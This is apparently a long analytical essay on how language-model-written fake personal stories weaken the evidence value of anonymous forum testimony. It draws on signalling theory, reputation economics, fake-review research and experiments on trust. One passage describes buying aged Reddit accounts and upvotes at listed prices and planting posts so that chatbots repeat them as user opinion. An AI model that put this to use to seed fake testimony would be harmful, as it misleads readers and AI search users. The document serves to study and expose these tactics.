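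Atencia-Linares and Artiga accept that deepfakes reduce the information in videos but deny that this is a serious threat. They draw on the study of animal signals, where mimics are common and signals stay useful anyway. Four things help to keep signals honest:

- The sender and the receiver may want the same outcome, as a hungry chick and its parent do.
- The body may make faking hard. A funnel-web spider shows its weight by shaking the web, and a light spider cannot shake it like a heavy one.
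- Faking may cost more than honesty.
- Other animals may punish cheats.

They find versions of all four in photography. For example, online sellers want accurate pictures as much as buyers do, and news organisations punish photographers who alter images.

An anonymous story about the reassessment rule has hardly any of this protection. The lobby group and the reader want different things. Nothing ties the words to a real hospital bed the way a camera ties a picture to a scene. An invented story now takes less effort to write than a true one, and a banned account can return under another name. Atencia-Linares and Artiga say that a signal may lose its force if honest and dishonest versions become equally easy to produce and the other safeguards are weak. Their account therefore gives much more reason for optimism about cameras than about anonymous text.

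They also point out that reliability depends on the consequences of errors as well as their frequency. An insect may do well to visit every flower, even if most are fakes without pollen, provided that a wasted visit does little harm and missing a real flower is a serious loss. The same applies to the thread. Someone with a reassessment next week and an operation booked for the same day should ring the agency after reading the hospital comment, even if its likelihood ratio is only 1.30, because the call takes ten minutes and they could otherwise lose eleven weeks of payments. A voter deciding whether to oppose the rule nationally needs better evidence.

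Atencia-Linares and Artiga add that fakes depend on the signals they copy. If harmless mimics became too common, predators would stop avoiding the warning pattern and the mimics would lose their protection. Atencia-Linares and Artiga therefore expect fakes and honest signals to settle into a balance. An operator who wants readers to believe a particular story has a similar reason not to flood a forum with fakes. But several operators may each post a little and together post too much, and some may want readers to stop believing any of the stories. Harris describes propaganda that spreads incompatible stories until people hesitate to believe anything.

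Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse*, objects to the idea that deepfakes will destroy our shared sense of reality. On this view, learning from a photograph depends on a social practice with norms for taking, editing and publishing pictures. Deceptive deepfakes break those norms and weaken video as evidence, but only by degrees, because people have always broken them. Eugène Appert sold staged montages of atrocities in the Paris Commune of 1871 as genuine scenes. After another photographer was tried over portraits that supposedly showed ghosts, a New York newspaper asked in 1869 who could trust a photograph anymore. Newspaper photographers later built trust by making "faker" a professional insult, without any new detection technology.

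Habgood-Coote is right that the loss is one of degree, as Fallis's own measure implies, but a fall in the likelihood ratio from 5 to 1.30 leaves the hospital story with almost no weight. Norms also work best on people who could lose their reputations and jobs, as press photographers could. The most relevant precedent in Habgood-Coote's paper is the Twitter hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing, which Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started in 2014 and users attached to accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. The campaign shows that a community can police invented identities without special software, but it relied on users noticing that something was off, which is harder when a capable model writes the posts.

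### Which uses of stories survive

The arithmetic affects some of the five jobs of a personal story much more than others. The most affected is showing how common something is, because that depends on the number of stories, which both f and p distort. Confirming a few stories does not fix this, since a reader would still need to know how many of the others are real and what share of the people affected chose to post.

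Stories can also show that something happens at all, and one genuine case is enough for that. Suppose one genuine commenter in a thousand would describe losing money over a hospital stay if this ever happened, and none would if it didn't. Without fakes, the first such comment proves that it happens. If 1% of commenters are synthetic and all of them tell this story, the comment's likelihood ratio is only 1.10. However, the damage is easy to undo. If one patient shows a journalist the agency's letter, that refutes the minister's promise that nobody will lose money this way, however many invented patients are in the same forum.

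Standing, the speaker's claim to be heard as someone who has lived under the rule, depends instead on the chance that this commenter is genuine. At a synthetic share of 5%, that chance is 66% if the claim about the rule is true and 28% if it is false. So even if outside evidence makes a reader certain that the agency takes money from hospital patients, there is still about a one-in-three chance that the patient they are deferring to is invented. People may respect the speaker anyway, as passers-by in the North Carolina study did when a research assistant told them stories they could not check.

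An invented story can still convey some of what an experience is like. Novels have taught readers about debt and illness even though no one believed the events took place. An invented account of eleven weeks without money could do the same if it is accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the account alone whether it is. If it describes which bills fall due first, that is best checked with a welfare adviser.

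The same goes for practical advice. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on Reddit, notes that "This happened to me" is a different kind of evidence from "this is what you could do". Someone who reads that patients should ask the ward for a dated letter can judge the advice without knowing who gave it. But AI search tools blur the difference. First-person singular words made up 3.3% of the text in the comments the audit traced, compared with 0.06% in the summaries written by Reddit Answers, the site's own AI search. A summary can describe one person's experience in the same neutral voice as something many people reported. Someone who reads only the summary can't see that a claim began as an anonymous story, and so can't discount it.

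A reason that others can check does not depend on f or p. For example, whether the rule makes an exception for people in hospital depends on its wording, no matter who raised the question. An invented story about a patient can even help the debate if it includes a point that everyone else had missed.

An operator still decides which points the invented patients raise, and may have them raise thirty to keep opponents busy checking. There are also limits to what the text of a rule can show. It can establish that officials are allowed to stop a hospital patient's money, but finding out how often they do so requires the agency's records or a checked sample of cases.

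## What does the economics of reputation predict when stories cost nothing to fake?

Economic models predict that when anyone can invent a story for free, readers trust every story less, some honest people stop posting, and communities distrust newcomers. The best field evidence comes from product reviews. Sellers post more fakes where faking is cheap, and shoppers can hardly tell which products have them. Personal stories have fewer safeguards than reviews, and people can now buy the signals that forums offer instead, such as an old account.

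### Why honest people leave

In George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, sellers know whether their car is any good and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. That price is too low for owners of the best cars, so they don't sell. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. In the extreme case only lemons are left, although buyers would have paid a fair price for a good car.

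In the thread about disability payments, belief takes the place of the price. Suppose 100 people lost money because they were in hospital, and each will post if being believed is worth more to them than the privacy they give up. For illustration, suppose the value of being believed equals the percentage of stories that are genuine, and the value people place on their privacy is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without fakes, all 100 post. If an operator adds 50 invented patients, only two thirds of the stories are genuine, so the third of patients who value their privacy most withdraw. That leaves 67 genuine stories out of 117, or 57%, and ten more patients withdraw. Withdrawals continue until the thread has 50 real patients and 50 invented ones. In this example, each invented patient drives out one real patient, so 100 invented patients would drive out all the real ones.

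People would probably leave real threads more slowly, because they also post to warn others or to find someone in the same position. But the first to leave are those with the most to lose from telling their story, such as survivors of assault or people with a stigmatised illness.

### Free talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that is free to send and that the receiver cannot check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can still be informative if the sender's and receiver's interests are close enough. Suppose a campaigner knows how much harm the reassessment rule does on a scale from 0 to 100, while the reader initially considers every value equally likely. The campaigner wants the reader to believe a number 5 points above the truth. The campaigner cannot credibly give the exact figure, because if the reader believed it, the campaigner would add 5.

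Vaguer statements can be credible. The campaigner can say that the harm is small (below about 13), medium (13 to 47) or large (above 47). If the true figure is exactly 13, a reader who hears "small" will guess about 7, and a reader who hears "medium" will guess 30. Both guesses are equally far from 18, the guess the campaigner wants, so lying gains nothing. But a campaigner who wants the reader to be wrong by 25 points or more cannot credibly say anything.

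This works only if readers know the size of the bias. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, point out that such models treat the sender's identity and motives as common knowledge, whereas someone reading an anonymous hotel review cannot tell whether a guest or the owner wrote it. Readers of the hospital comment have the same problem. They could allow for a lobby group's bias if the group signed its name, but an invented patient appears to have no bias.

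Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market describes how people can prove something about themselves that others cannot see. In the model, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, and employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling teaches nothing useful, but a year of it costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Strong workers spend 0.75 on schooling and keep 1.25, more than the 1 they would get without it. Weak workers would keep only 0.5 after spending 1.5, so they choose the wage of 1. Schooling separates the two groups only because it costs weak workers more.

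A long, detailed story used to be some evidence of honesty, because it took more effort for a liar to invent than for a real patient to tell. A liar can now have a language model write the story, while a real patient still gives up privacy by telling one. Honest people therefore give up more than liars do, so a detailed story no longer distinguishes between them.

### Why newcomers pay for free names

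Reputation might encourage honesty where costly signals cannot, because a person who wants to be believed next year has a reason to tell the truth today. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes what happens to this incentive when people can change their names for free.

In their model, people meet in random pairs each round. If both behave well, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. Everyone can see the record attached to each name. If people cannot change names, they behave well, because a cheat's partner in the next round will cheat them in return. If people can change names, a cheat can gain 2 and return as a newcomer with a clean record.

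A community can deter members from cheating and returning under new names by making newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it. A veteran who cheats another veteran must start again from the bottom. If a tenth of the members leave and are replaced each round, veterans must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time for the deterrent to work. When a share α of members leaves each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of what full cooperation would bring, or about 5% in this example. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large community with a few malicious or careless members, no stable arrangement does much better. Free names therefore lead to distrust of newcomers, even if nearly all of them are honest.

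Their main examples come from health-support forums in the 1990s. One woman claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When members of the group found her out, she moved on to other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard of "dying of AIDS". In another case, someone who said she was a 15-year-old called Kim deceived a group of about 400 parents of premature babies for months. Many parents stopped posting afterwards. The rest agreed to give a coordinator information to prove they were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

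AI-written stories break two assumptions of the model. The first is that everyone sees who cheated, but forum members may never learn that the patient in a story was invented, so the account that posted it keeps its clean record. The second is that members spend their own time on their dues, but software can do this for a thousand accounts at once.

Friedman and Resnick also considered an entry fee, but objected that a fee high enough to deter rich cheats would keep out poor but honest people. In the disability thread, almost any fee would be affordable for the lobby group but too high for someone who has just lost eleven weeks of payments. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single pseudonym that the person cannot replace, which amounts to an early form of personhood check.

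### One operator, many accounts

Dues, votes and head counts all depend on different accounts belonging to different people. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when someone gains influence by creating many false identities. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a study of networks in which computers rely on one another to store files or check results.

Douceur showed that without an authority everyone trusts, a computer can prove it is distinct from the others only by doing a task that one machine could not do twice at the same time. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest machine can therefore pass as ten machines. If the network does not test all its members at once, even one machine can pass the tests one after another under any number of names.

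Asking members to vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem. If the network admits anyone five members vouch for, an attacker who controls five identities can admit any number of others. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker who can pass only one test at a time can show a different name to each group of five. In a network of 1,000 honest members, the attacker would end up with 200 accepted identities.

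Most forums judged whether a member was a real person by whether they wrote like one. Douceur quotes the internet researcher Judith Donath, who notes that some claim people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Language models remove most of the limit that time and energy imposed. Moderators who approve new members after a short chat, or because regulars vouch for them, are using the kind of test that Douceur showed an attacker can pass repeatedly.

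### When everyone expects manipulation

Readers who expect fakes will discount what they read, and campaigners will take this into account. *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (Dellarocas, 2006) analysed this for firms that post anonymous praise of their own products among honest customers' opinions. Posting costs the firms money. Readers know that firms do it, but not which messages are fake.

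The result depends on which firms fake more. Suppose honest customers would rate one product 4.0 on average and a rival 3.0. Individual ratings vary a lot, so readers need several to tell which product is better. The ratings below are invented for illustration.

| What the sellers do | Better product's average | Worse product's average | Ratings needed to tell them apart, compared with no faking |
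|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fakes | 4.0 | 3.0 | Same |
| Better seller adds 0.5, worse adds 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 | About half |
| Better seller adds 0.1, worse adds 0.5 | 4.1 | 3.5 | Nearly three times |
| Both add 0.3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Same |

If better sellers fake more, the gap widens and readers learn more from the forum than they would without any fakes, but if worse sellers fake more, readers learn less. Better sellers will fake more if the gain from a little extra praise, minus its cost, rises with product quality, and worse sellers will fake more if it falls.

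The last row shows how sellers can get trapped. Readers who know that everyone adds 0.3 simply subtract it, so the fakes deceive nobody. But if one seller stops, readers will still subtract 0.3 and treat its honest 4.0 as 3.7. Dellarocas calls this a "rat race". When honest opinions are precise enough, every type of firm and society as a whole would be better off if manipulation were impossible. Technology that makes faking more expensive reduces the waste. As honest reviews accumulate, firms gain more from such technology than readers do, presumably because readers can already learn the truth from the reviews while firms still have to pay for fakes.

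Other models make different predictions about who fakes more. Mayzlin and colleagues describe one, also from 2006, in which makers of worse products spend more on fake praise. In *Manipulation Through Biased Product Reviews* (Aköz, Arbatli and Celik, 2020), good and bad sellers both always fake, and the price determines which fakes more. At a high price, buyers need strong evidence before they will buy, and a good seller has more to gain from supplying it. At a low price, the bad seller fakes more.

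Campaigns face the same trap. If readers assume that both the charity and the lobby group pad the thread with invented patients, a charity that posts only real ones will seem to have found fewer cases than it has. It then loses influence by refusing to lie, and its patients lose credibility even though they did nothing wrong.

Two assumptions in these economic models fail when a language model writes the stories. The first is that each fake costs money, which limits how many a seller posts and helps readers estimate how much to discount the reviews. If another invented patient costs nothing and still helps, an operator has no reason to stop until the number of stories looks suspicious, and readers can't tell how much to discount them. The second is that there are plenty of honest opinions. A popular kettle may have thousands of honest reviews, but few people can give an honest account of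 losing disability payments while in hospital.

### What fake reviews show

Economists have tested parts of this theory on hotels, restaurants and Amazon products. Mayzlin and colleagues compared hotel reviews on two websites. Anyone could post on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months, so fakes were much cheaper to post on TripAdvisor. The researchers checked whether reviews differed more between the two sites for hotels with more reason to cheat, such as independent hotels with small owners, which have less reputation at risk than big chains. This method did not require them to identify individual fakes.

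One study estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews there, 37 of them with five stars. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The study compared TripAdvisor with another site, and its estimates assume that the two sites' users do not differ in how much they like independent hotels or their neighbours, which the researchers could only partly check.

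Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, studied restaurant reviews on Yelp. They used the reviews that Yelp's filter had set aside, about 16% of the total, as a stand-in for fakes. Restaurants were more likely to fake reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were less likely to do so than independent restaurants. Restaurants that faced more competition received more fake negative reviews. Because the filter makes mistakes, Luca and Zervas also looked at businesses that Yelp had caught buying reviews in a sting.

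In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) observed the trade directly by having research assistants join private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. The assistants recorded about 1,500 products of many kinds whose sellers were buying reviews between October 2019 and June 2020. Typically, the reviewer bought the product on Amazon and left a five-star review, which Amazon labelled a "verified purchase". The seller then refunded the price through PayPal, sometimes with $5 to $10 on top. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the products' average ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, which suggests that sellers had bought reviews mostly for worse products.

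Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024), in *Misinformation and Mistrust*, reached the same conclusion from these data. They estimated that a genuine reviewer would be satisfied with a product 41% of the time if its seller bought reviews and 64% if not. On Amazon, sellers of worse products faked more reviews, which made reviews less informative.

The same researchers showed product pages to 401 people and paid them for accurately estimating the chance that each seller had bought reviews. The average guess was 42% for sellers who had and 39% for those who hadn't. In a smaller test, 100 people could read the reviews, and most chose to. Their average guesses were 35.2% and 34.8%, so reading the reviews did not help. These reviews came from 2019 and 2020, when people still wrote them. A seller with a language model can now fill a page with more varied and specific reviews.

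Fake reviews also change what people buy. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* reports an experiment in which 10,000 people in Britain each chose one of five equally priced products on a copy of Amazon. Some versions of the site included fake reviews, which led more people to choose worse products, at an estimated loss of 12 cents for each dollar spent.

Gandhi and colleagues also simulated the whole market. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, fakes raised the unit sales of sellers who bought them by an average of 27.2% and cut those of honest sellers by 4.4%. In one simulation, they removed all the fakes but left shoppers as suspicious as before. Honest sellers still earned about 1.7% less profit than they would have if shoppers had trusted reviews. Shoppers were slightly better off, because honest sellers who could no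 longer stand out by their ratings cut their prices.

When readers of a forum stop trusting honest patients, the patients have no price to cut, so readers lose the information and get nothing in return. Suspicion is therefore likely to damage a debate more than it damages shopping.

Platforms may have little reason to remove fakes. The 2024 draft of *Misinformation and Mistrust* found that Amazon would lose a little revenue if it eliminated both fake reviews and shoppers' mistrust. The 2025 version concluded that fakes do harm the platform in the end. However, UCLA Anderson Review reports that removing them quietly, as Amazon does, still costs it the most revenue in the short run, because sales fall and shoppers do not become more trusting.

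### Why reviews are easier to check than personal stories

Sellers faked verified purchases on Amazon, but each fake cost them a product and a refund. A shopping site has several other ways to keep reviews honest that a discussion forum lacks.

| | Product review | Story about losing money while in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a link to the event | The site holds a record of the sale | The agency and the hospital hold records that the forum cannot see |
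| Other witnesses | Many people buy the same product | Perhaps a relative or a nurse |
| Correction over time | Disappointed buyers leave bad reviews | Nothing that happens later exposes an invented patient |
| What proof costs an honest person | Almost nothing | Letters that show their name and medical history |

A forum that required documents would exclude fakes along with people whose experiences left no record, such as the many assault survivors who never go to the police or a doctor. Friedman and Resnick noted that support forums for illnesses such as AIDS could not function without anonymity, because members fear what would happen if people they know found out. Some of the readers who most need true accounts can get them only from people who are unwilling to prove their stories.

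A personal story also usually describes one event, whereas reviews describe a product that stays much the same from one buyer to the next. Reviews will eventually show that a kettle is bad, even if the seller paid for the first fifty reviews, but a hundred more comments in the thread cannot show whether a particular patient lost eleven weeks of payments.

### What an old account is worth

Forums cannot check whether the events in a story happened, so many check the account that posted it instead. Reddit shows an account's age and its "karma", a score based on other users' votes on its posts, and some of its forums block accounts that are too new or have too little karma. The economic case for these rules is that an established account is worth something, so its owner will not want to lose it. An opinion piece in the Press Herald made this argument about Twitter, now X. Verified accounts from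 2009, like the writer's, sold for about $900, so the writer was in effect putting down a $900 deposit with every tweet.

But operators can buy accounts. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) listed the prices sellers were advertising on 2 November 2026. A new Reddit account cost 9.3 cents and one registered in 2022 cost 55.5 cents, a difference of 46 cents for about four years of age. A comment posted from an "aged" account cost 20 cents, and an upvote, which moves a post or comment higher on the page, cost two cents. At those prices, an operator could place twenty invented patients in the disability thread and give each of them twenty upvotes for $12. In 2017 the broadband industry's group paid about 50 cents for each of its fake comments, which came with no votes or account history.

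Karma is more expensive. A post from an account with at least 500 karma was advertised at $15, so twenty would cost $300. That might deter someone with a personal grudge, but hardly a lobby group. Buyers may get less than they pay for. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, and some of the accounts for sale may not last long.

According to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), brands are planting stealth marketing on Reddit so that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini will mention their products. The chatbots draw on Reddit because its users have a reputation for speaking frankly. Novaknown describes how a brand can buy an old account and a few votes, post what looks like a satisfied customer's story, and wait for a chatbot to repeat it as what people on Reddit think. About 20 upvotes, which cost 40 cents, can lift a planted post into the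 range that chatbots quote. A fake testimonial can then reach people who never saw the original thread.

Operators can also build up accounts themselves instead of buying them. In 2018 Reddit banned 944 accounts tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency. Only 282 had earned any karma, and Reddit's ordinary moderation had already removed 145 of those 282. A rule that required karma would have stopped most of the Russian accounts. It would do less against accounts that use a language model, because people vote for comments they find convincing or enjoyable, and models write such comments easily, as they did for the University of Zurich's accounts on r/ChangeMyView.

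An account's history can still help a reader judge a personal story if the history is specific. An account that has discussed kidney dialysis and benefits appeals in one town since 2019 is better evidence than an account that is just as old but has no such history, because people who sell old accounts are unlikely to have many with the right past. Language models could not write such a history convincingly in 2019, so someone faking a story would have to find a real account to buy. This advantage will shrink as newer accounts run by software build up years of consistent posts.

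Rules about account age and karma fall hardest on the people whose testimony matters most to a debate. Someone whose payments stopped last week may open an account the same day to ask for help, or use a new one so that neighbours and employers cannot connect the illness to their usual name. A moderator cannot tell that account from a fake one. The real patient must wait weeks to post, while someone running fake accounts can pay less than a dollar to skip the wait.

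## Do people stop believing real accounts?

Readers of a thread that may contain fabricated stories can believe an invented story or disbelieve a real one. Experiments mostly show the first error. People tend to take what they read at face value until a label, a warning or an odd turn of phrase makes them think of AI, and then they doubt some honest writers too. This is the spillover of suspicion, the distrust of genuine accounts that comes from knowing that fabricated ones are around.

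### The replicant effect

Some of the earliest experiments on this question used Airbnb host profiles. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate their trust in each host from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written all the profiles, and the researchers varied only what they told the raters.

In one experiment, Jakesch and colleagues told some people that the hosts had written all ten profiles and others that an AI system had written them all. Both groups gave the hosts an average trustworthiness rating of 66.64. In the next experiment, they told people that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which or how many. The more strongly people suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted the host. The researchers called this the replicant effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

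A third experiment, with 208 people, used 30 new profiles. Other raters had picked the 15 that looked most like AI writing and the 15 that looked least like it.

| What the researchers told raters | Trust in human-looking profiles | Trust in AI-looking profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| AI wrote some (no labels) | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| AI wrote some (labels on the AI-looking ones) | 71.3 | 68.7 |
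| AI wrote some (raters first guessed who wrote each profile) | 69.4 | 66.2 |

Telling people that AI had written some of the profiles lowered their trust only in hosts whose profiles looked AI-written. Ratings of those hosts fell by one to five points, and fell most when raters first had to guess whether a person or AI had written each profile. Ratings of hosts with human-looking profiles stayed level or rose by no more than chance could explain. All the hosts had written their own profiles, so the raters were wrong to trust some of them less.

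Five points is a small loss, but suspicion of a particular profile was associated with a larger one. In the group that guessed whether profiles were AI-generated, hosts whose profiles seemed "definitely AI-generated" averaged 61.7, compared with 78.3 for "definitely human-written". Suspicion may not explain the whole gap, because people may be quicker to call a profile AI-written if they already dislike it.

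The Airbnb raters suspected only that a real host had let software write the profile. A reader of the disability thread may suspect that the patient does not exist, so a real patient could lose much more than five points. None of the experiments described here mixed invented stories into a thread and then measured how much readers believed the true ones.

Later tests disagree about how general the effect is. Joos and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which AI-altered video reduced trust, most strongly when people also saw unaltered video, as the replicant effect would predict. But they also cite Li and Yang (2024), who put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human writing and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible people thought the text was. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) reported no effect for text messages, and pointed out that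 Airbnb is a business platform, where people may see AI differently than they do on social media.

### Readers who get no warning

*Blissful (A)Ignorance*, by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar, shows that people have little suspicion of AI writing unless prompted. In the experiment, 647 Americans read an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a nanny job. ChatGPT wrote all the emails. The researchers told one group that Alex had written the message word by word, another that AI had written it, and a third that it could be either. They told a fourth group nothing about AI.

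Participants who were told nothing about who wrote the email judged Alex as favourably (0.43 on a standardised scale) as those who thought Alex had written it (0.39). Those who knew that AI had written it judged Alex far more harshly (−0.94). Those who were told it could be either gave an average of 0.13, as expected if they put the chance that AI wrote it at about 19%. Yet 46% of all participants had used AI to write or edit a message of their own in the previous two weeks.

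Using AI does not seem to make people warier of others. In The Conversation, Molnar described two experiments with more than 1,300 people in which heavy AI users were just as likely as non-users to assume that a message was written by a person.

Trust also holds up when money is at stake. *Experimental Evidence for Efficiency Gains on Trust via AI-Mediated Communication* reports two studies in which 1,637 people played a trust game, where one player hands money to another and hopes to get some of the proceeds back. Some participants could first write a message to win trust, with or without AI help. The help made little or no difference to trust, even when the other player knew about it. This is encouraging for a patient who asks a chatbot to polish a true story, but it is weaker evidence about invented stories, since a player who had AI help was still a real person.

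Suspicion of AI use can hurt a writer even when AI use itself does not. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2021) tested a messaging app that suggested replies. The suggestions improved people's impressions of each other, but people thought less of partners they suspected of using them.

### The penalty for admitting to AI help

Forums could ask people to say when AI has worded their story, but readers think less of people who do. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people either a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT praised remote working. They then told participants that JT had written it alone, that JT had used AI to refine it, or that AI had written it without JT's help.

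On a seven-point scale, trust in the author of the social media post fell from 5.59 when JT wrote it alone to 4.80 with AI help and 4.15 when AI wrote it alone. For the email, AI help made no significant difference (5.53 against 5.38), but trust fell to 4.11 when AI wrote all of it. A forum comment is more like the post than the email.

The same people rated disclosure as important (5.40 out of 7) and expected to react to it about neutrally. Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox, because people ask for disclosure and then lose trust in those who provide it. A real patient who adds "a chatbot helped me word this" loses some of the trust that an operator who invents a patient and admits nothing keeps. This gives honest people a reason to hide their use of AI, and readers who find out later become more suspicious of everything else those people wrote.

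Other experiments have found the same penalty. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, summarises 13 experiments by other researchers, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not people had already suspected it. Sahebi and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi (2024) in which people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true and written by humans, because they assumed nobody had checked them. This is a clear example of the second error, doubting something true.

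### What happens in real discussions

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), Møller, Romero and colleagues built a forum where 680 Americans, in groups of five, discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had one of four AI writing tools, and the others had none.

In the groups without a tool, people believed that 13.8% of the other participants were using AI. Some may have opened a chatbot in another window, but each discussion lasted only ten minutes, so most of these suspicions were probably wrong. In the groups with a tool, the figure was between 38% and 44%, which may have been too low. In the groups with a chat assistant, 94% of people consulted it at least once, although only about one in seven of their comments shared wording with its answers.

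The tools also made comments longer and, in two of the four versions, made them seem less informative and lower in quality. Møller and colleagues concluded that AI lowers the quality of the rest of a conversation, even for people who don't use it. They measured how people rated the comments' quality, not whether people believed them.

Evidence from existing communities is less direct. On House086, a Chinese lymphoma forum with more than 166,000 members, patients often post a chatbot's reading of their test results. Feng He (2026), in *Catch the Patient, Not the AI*, analysed 337 threads in which members mentioned AI. Other members usually answered the medical or emotional need behind the post, often without mentioning the AI. In one thread, a chatbot's reading of some medical reports had alarmed a patient. Members read the uploaded reports themselves, reassured the patient and gave practical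 advice, and only one briefly suggested that the AI might be wrong. The study did not measure trust, but members would be unlikely to take this trouble if they doubted that the patients were real.

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) had 15 volunteers in mental-health forums use an AI writing tool to answer real forum posts, then interviewed them. The volunteers feared that if these tools became common, readers would doubt even replies that a person had written alone. Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". Nobody has yet measured whether it happens.

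The decline of question-and-answer sites need not mean that people have stopped trusting strangers, since chatbots that answer in seconds are enough to explain it. New questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, fell from 108,563 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 25,566 in December 2024, according to *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In a survey of 217 people and in 11 interviews, Pang and colleagues found that users went to AI for convenience and still turned to communities when a question was complex or depended on trust. They recruited partly on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, so they probably missed people who had given up on such sites.

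*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no drop in requests for information. It also ran two AI detectors on 223,775 comments from 149 communities, and neither showed that machine-written comments had become more common in informational communities than in the others. People may still be asking questions while trusting the answers less.

Readers sometimes accuse writers, unprompted, of using AI. Dibia collected 863 low-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in early 2026 and found suspicions of AI authorship in 4.4% of them. The share was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews). Gardening books were second, at under 6%. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" as a general insult for shallow writing, which Dibia calls ambient suspicion. In other cases, which Dibia calls corroborated, several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to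 evidence such as pasted chatbot replies or an author who did not seem to exist.

Dibia did not establish which books AI had written, but the distinction is useful in a forum. A reader who replies "nice try, ChatGPT" because the hospital comment has tidy paragraphs is acting only on ambient suspicion, while one who points out that the account posted last week as a surgeon in another country gives others something to check.

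Some accusations of being a bot are false. *RealityTest* (2026) gathered Reddit threads about people who could not tell humans from bots, including two titled "Looked like a bot, talked like a bot, but was not a bot" and "Girl thought I was an AI bot and ghosted me". Because the researchers searched for such threads, the titles show that false accusations happen but not how often.

### The liar's dividend

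Suspicion can also help the guilty, who can dismiss true evidence as fake when everyone knows that fakes exist. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using politicians who falsely claimed that reports of a scandal were misinformation. The researchers expected that a politician could use such claims to create uncertainty about what is true, or to rally core supporters by blaming opponents.

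Both strategies raised support for the politician among supporters of either party, and did so more than an apology or silence. Schiff and colleagues reported in the 2023 version of the paper that the claims worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media. In another experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain in support.

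Personal stories in a forum are written, and few will ever be fact-checked. If patients complain about the reassessment rule, a minister can reply that the thread is full of bots, which will sound more plausible if some of the accounts really are bots. A supporter of the rule could even plant a few clumsy fake patients and then expose them to make readers doubt the real ones. Schiff and colleagues did not test either case. The politicians in their study denied reports about themselves, whereas the minister would be denying that other people exist, which voters may find more offensive or easier to believe.

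The spillover also seems limited, since people who accepted a politician's false excuse did not go on to distrust the news in general.

### Sahebi and Formosa's dilemma

Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *The AI-mediated communication dilemma*, argue that AI threatens trust on social media in two respects. One is descriptive and concerns how people in fact react, and the other is normative and concerns how they ought to. The argument has four steps:

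1. When AI helps to write messages, people tend to trust what others tell them less.
2. Sometimes they are right to, because some of these messages deserve less trust.
3. Sometimes they are wrong to, and then they discriminate against honest speakers.
4. It is hard to know which kind of case one is dealing with.

People must therefore choose between trusting as much as before, and risking gullibility, or trusting less, and risking injustice.

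The first step of the argument is the weakest. Sahebi and Formosa say only that AI "roughly" lowers trust, and the experiments support this when people know about the AI or have a reason to suspect it. Without a reminder about AI, Zhu and Molnar's readers trusted what they read as if AI did not exist. So many readers are now on the gullible side of the dilemma without having chosen it. This could change quickly if a forum announces that it has found fakes.

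Some loss of trust is justified, because even one synthetic account for every hundred commenters makes a story much weaker evidence. But the loss can also be unjustified, as it was for the Airbnb hosts, who deserved the trust they lost.

The fourth step holds when readers have only the text to judge by, since they are poor at spotting AI writing. But they can often also consider the account's history, whether anyone can check the claim, and who would gain from inventing it. These clues can help them tell some justified doubts from unjustified ones.

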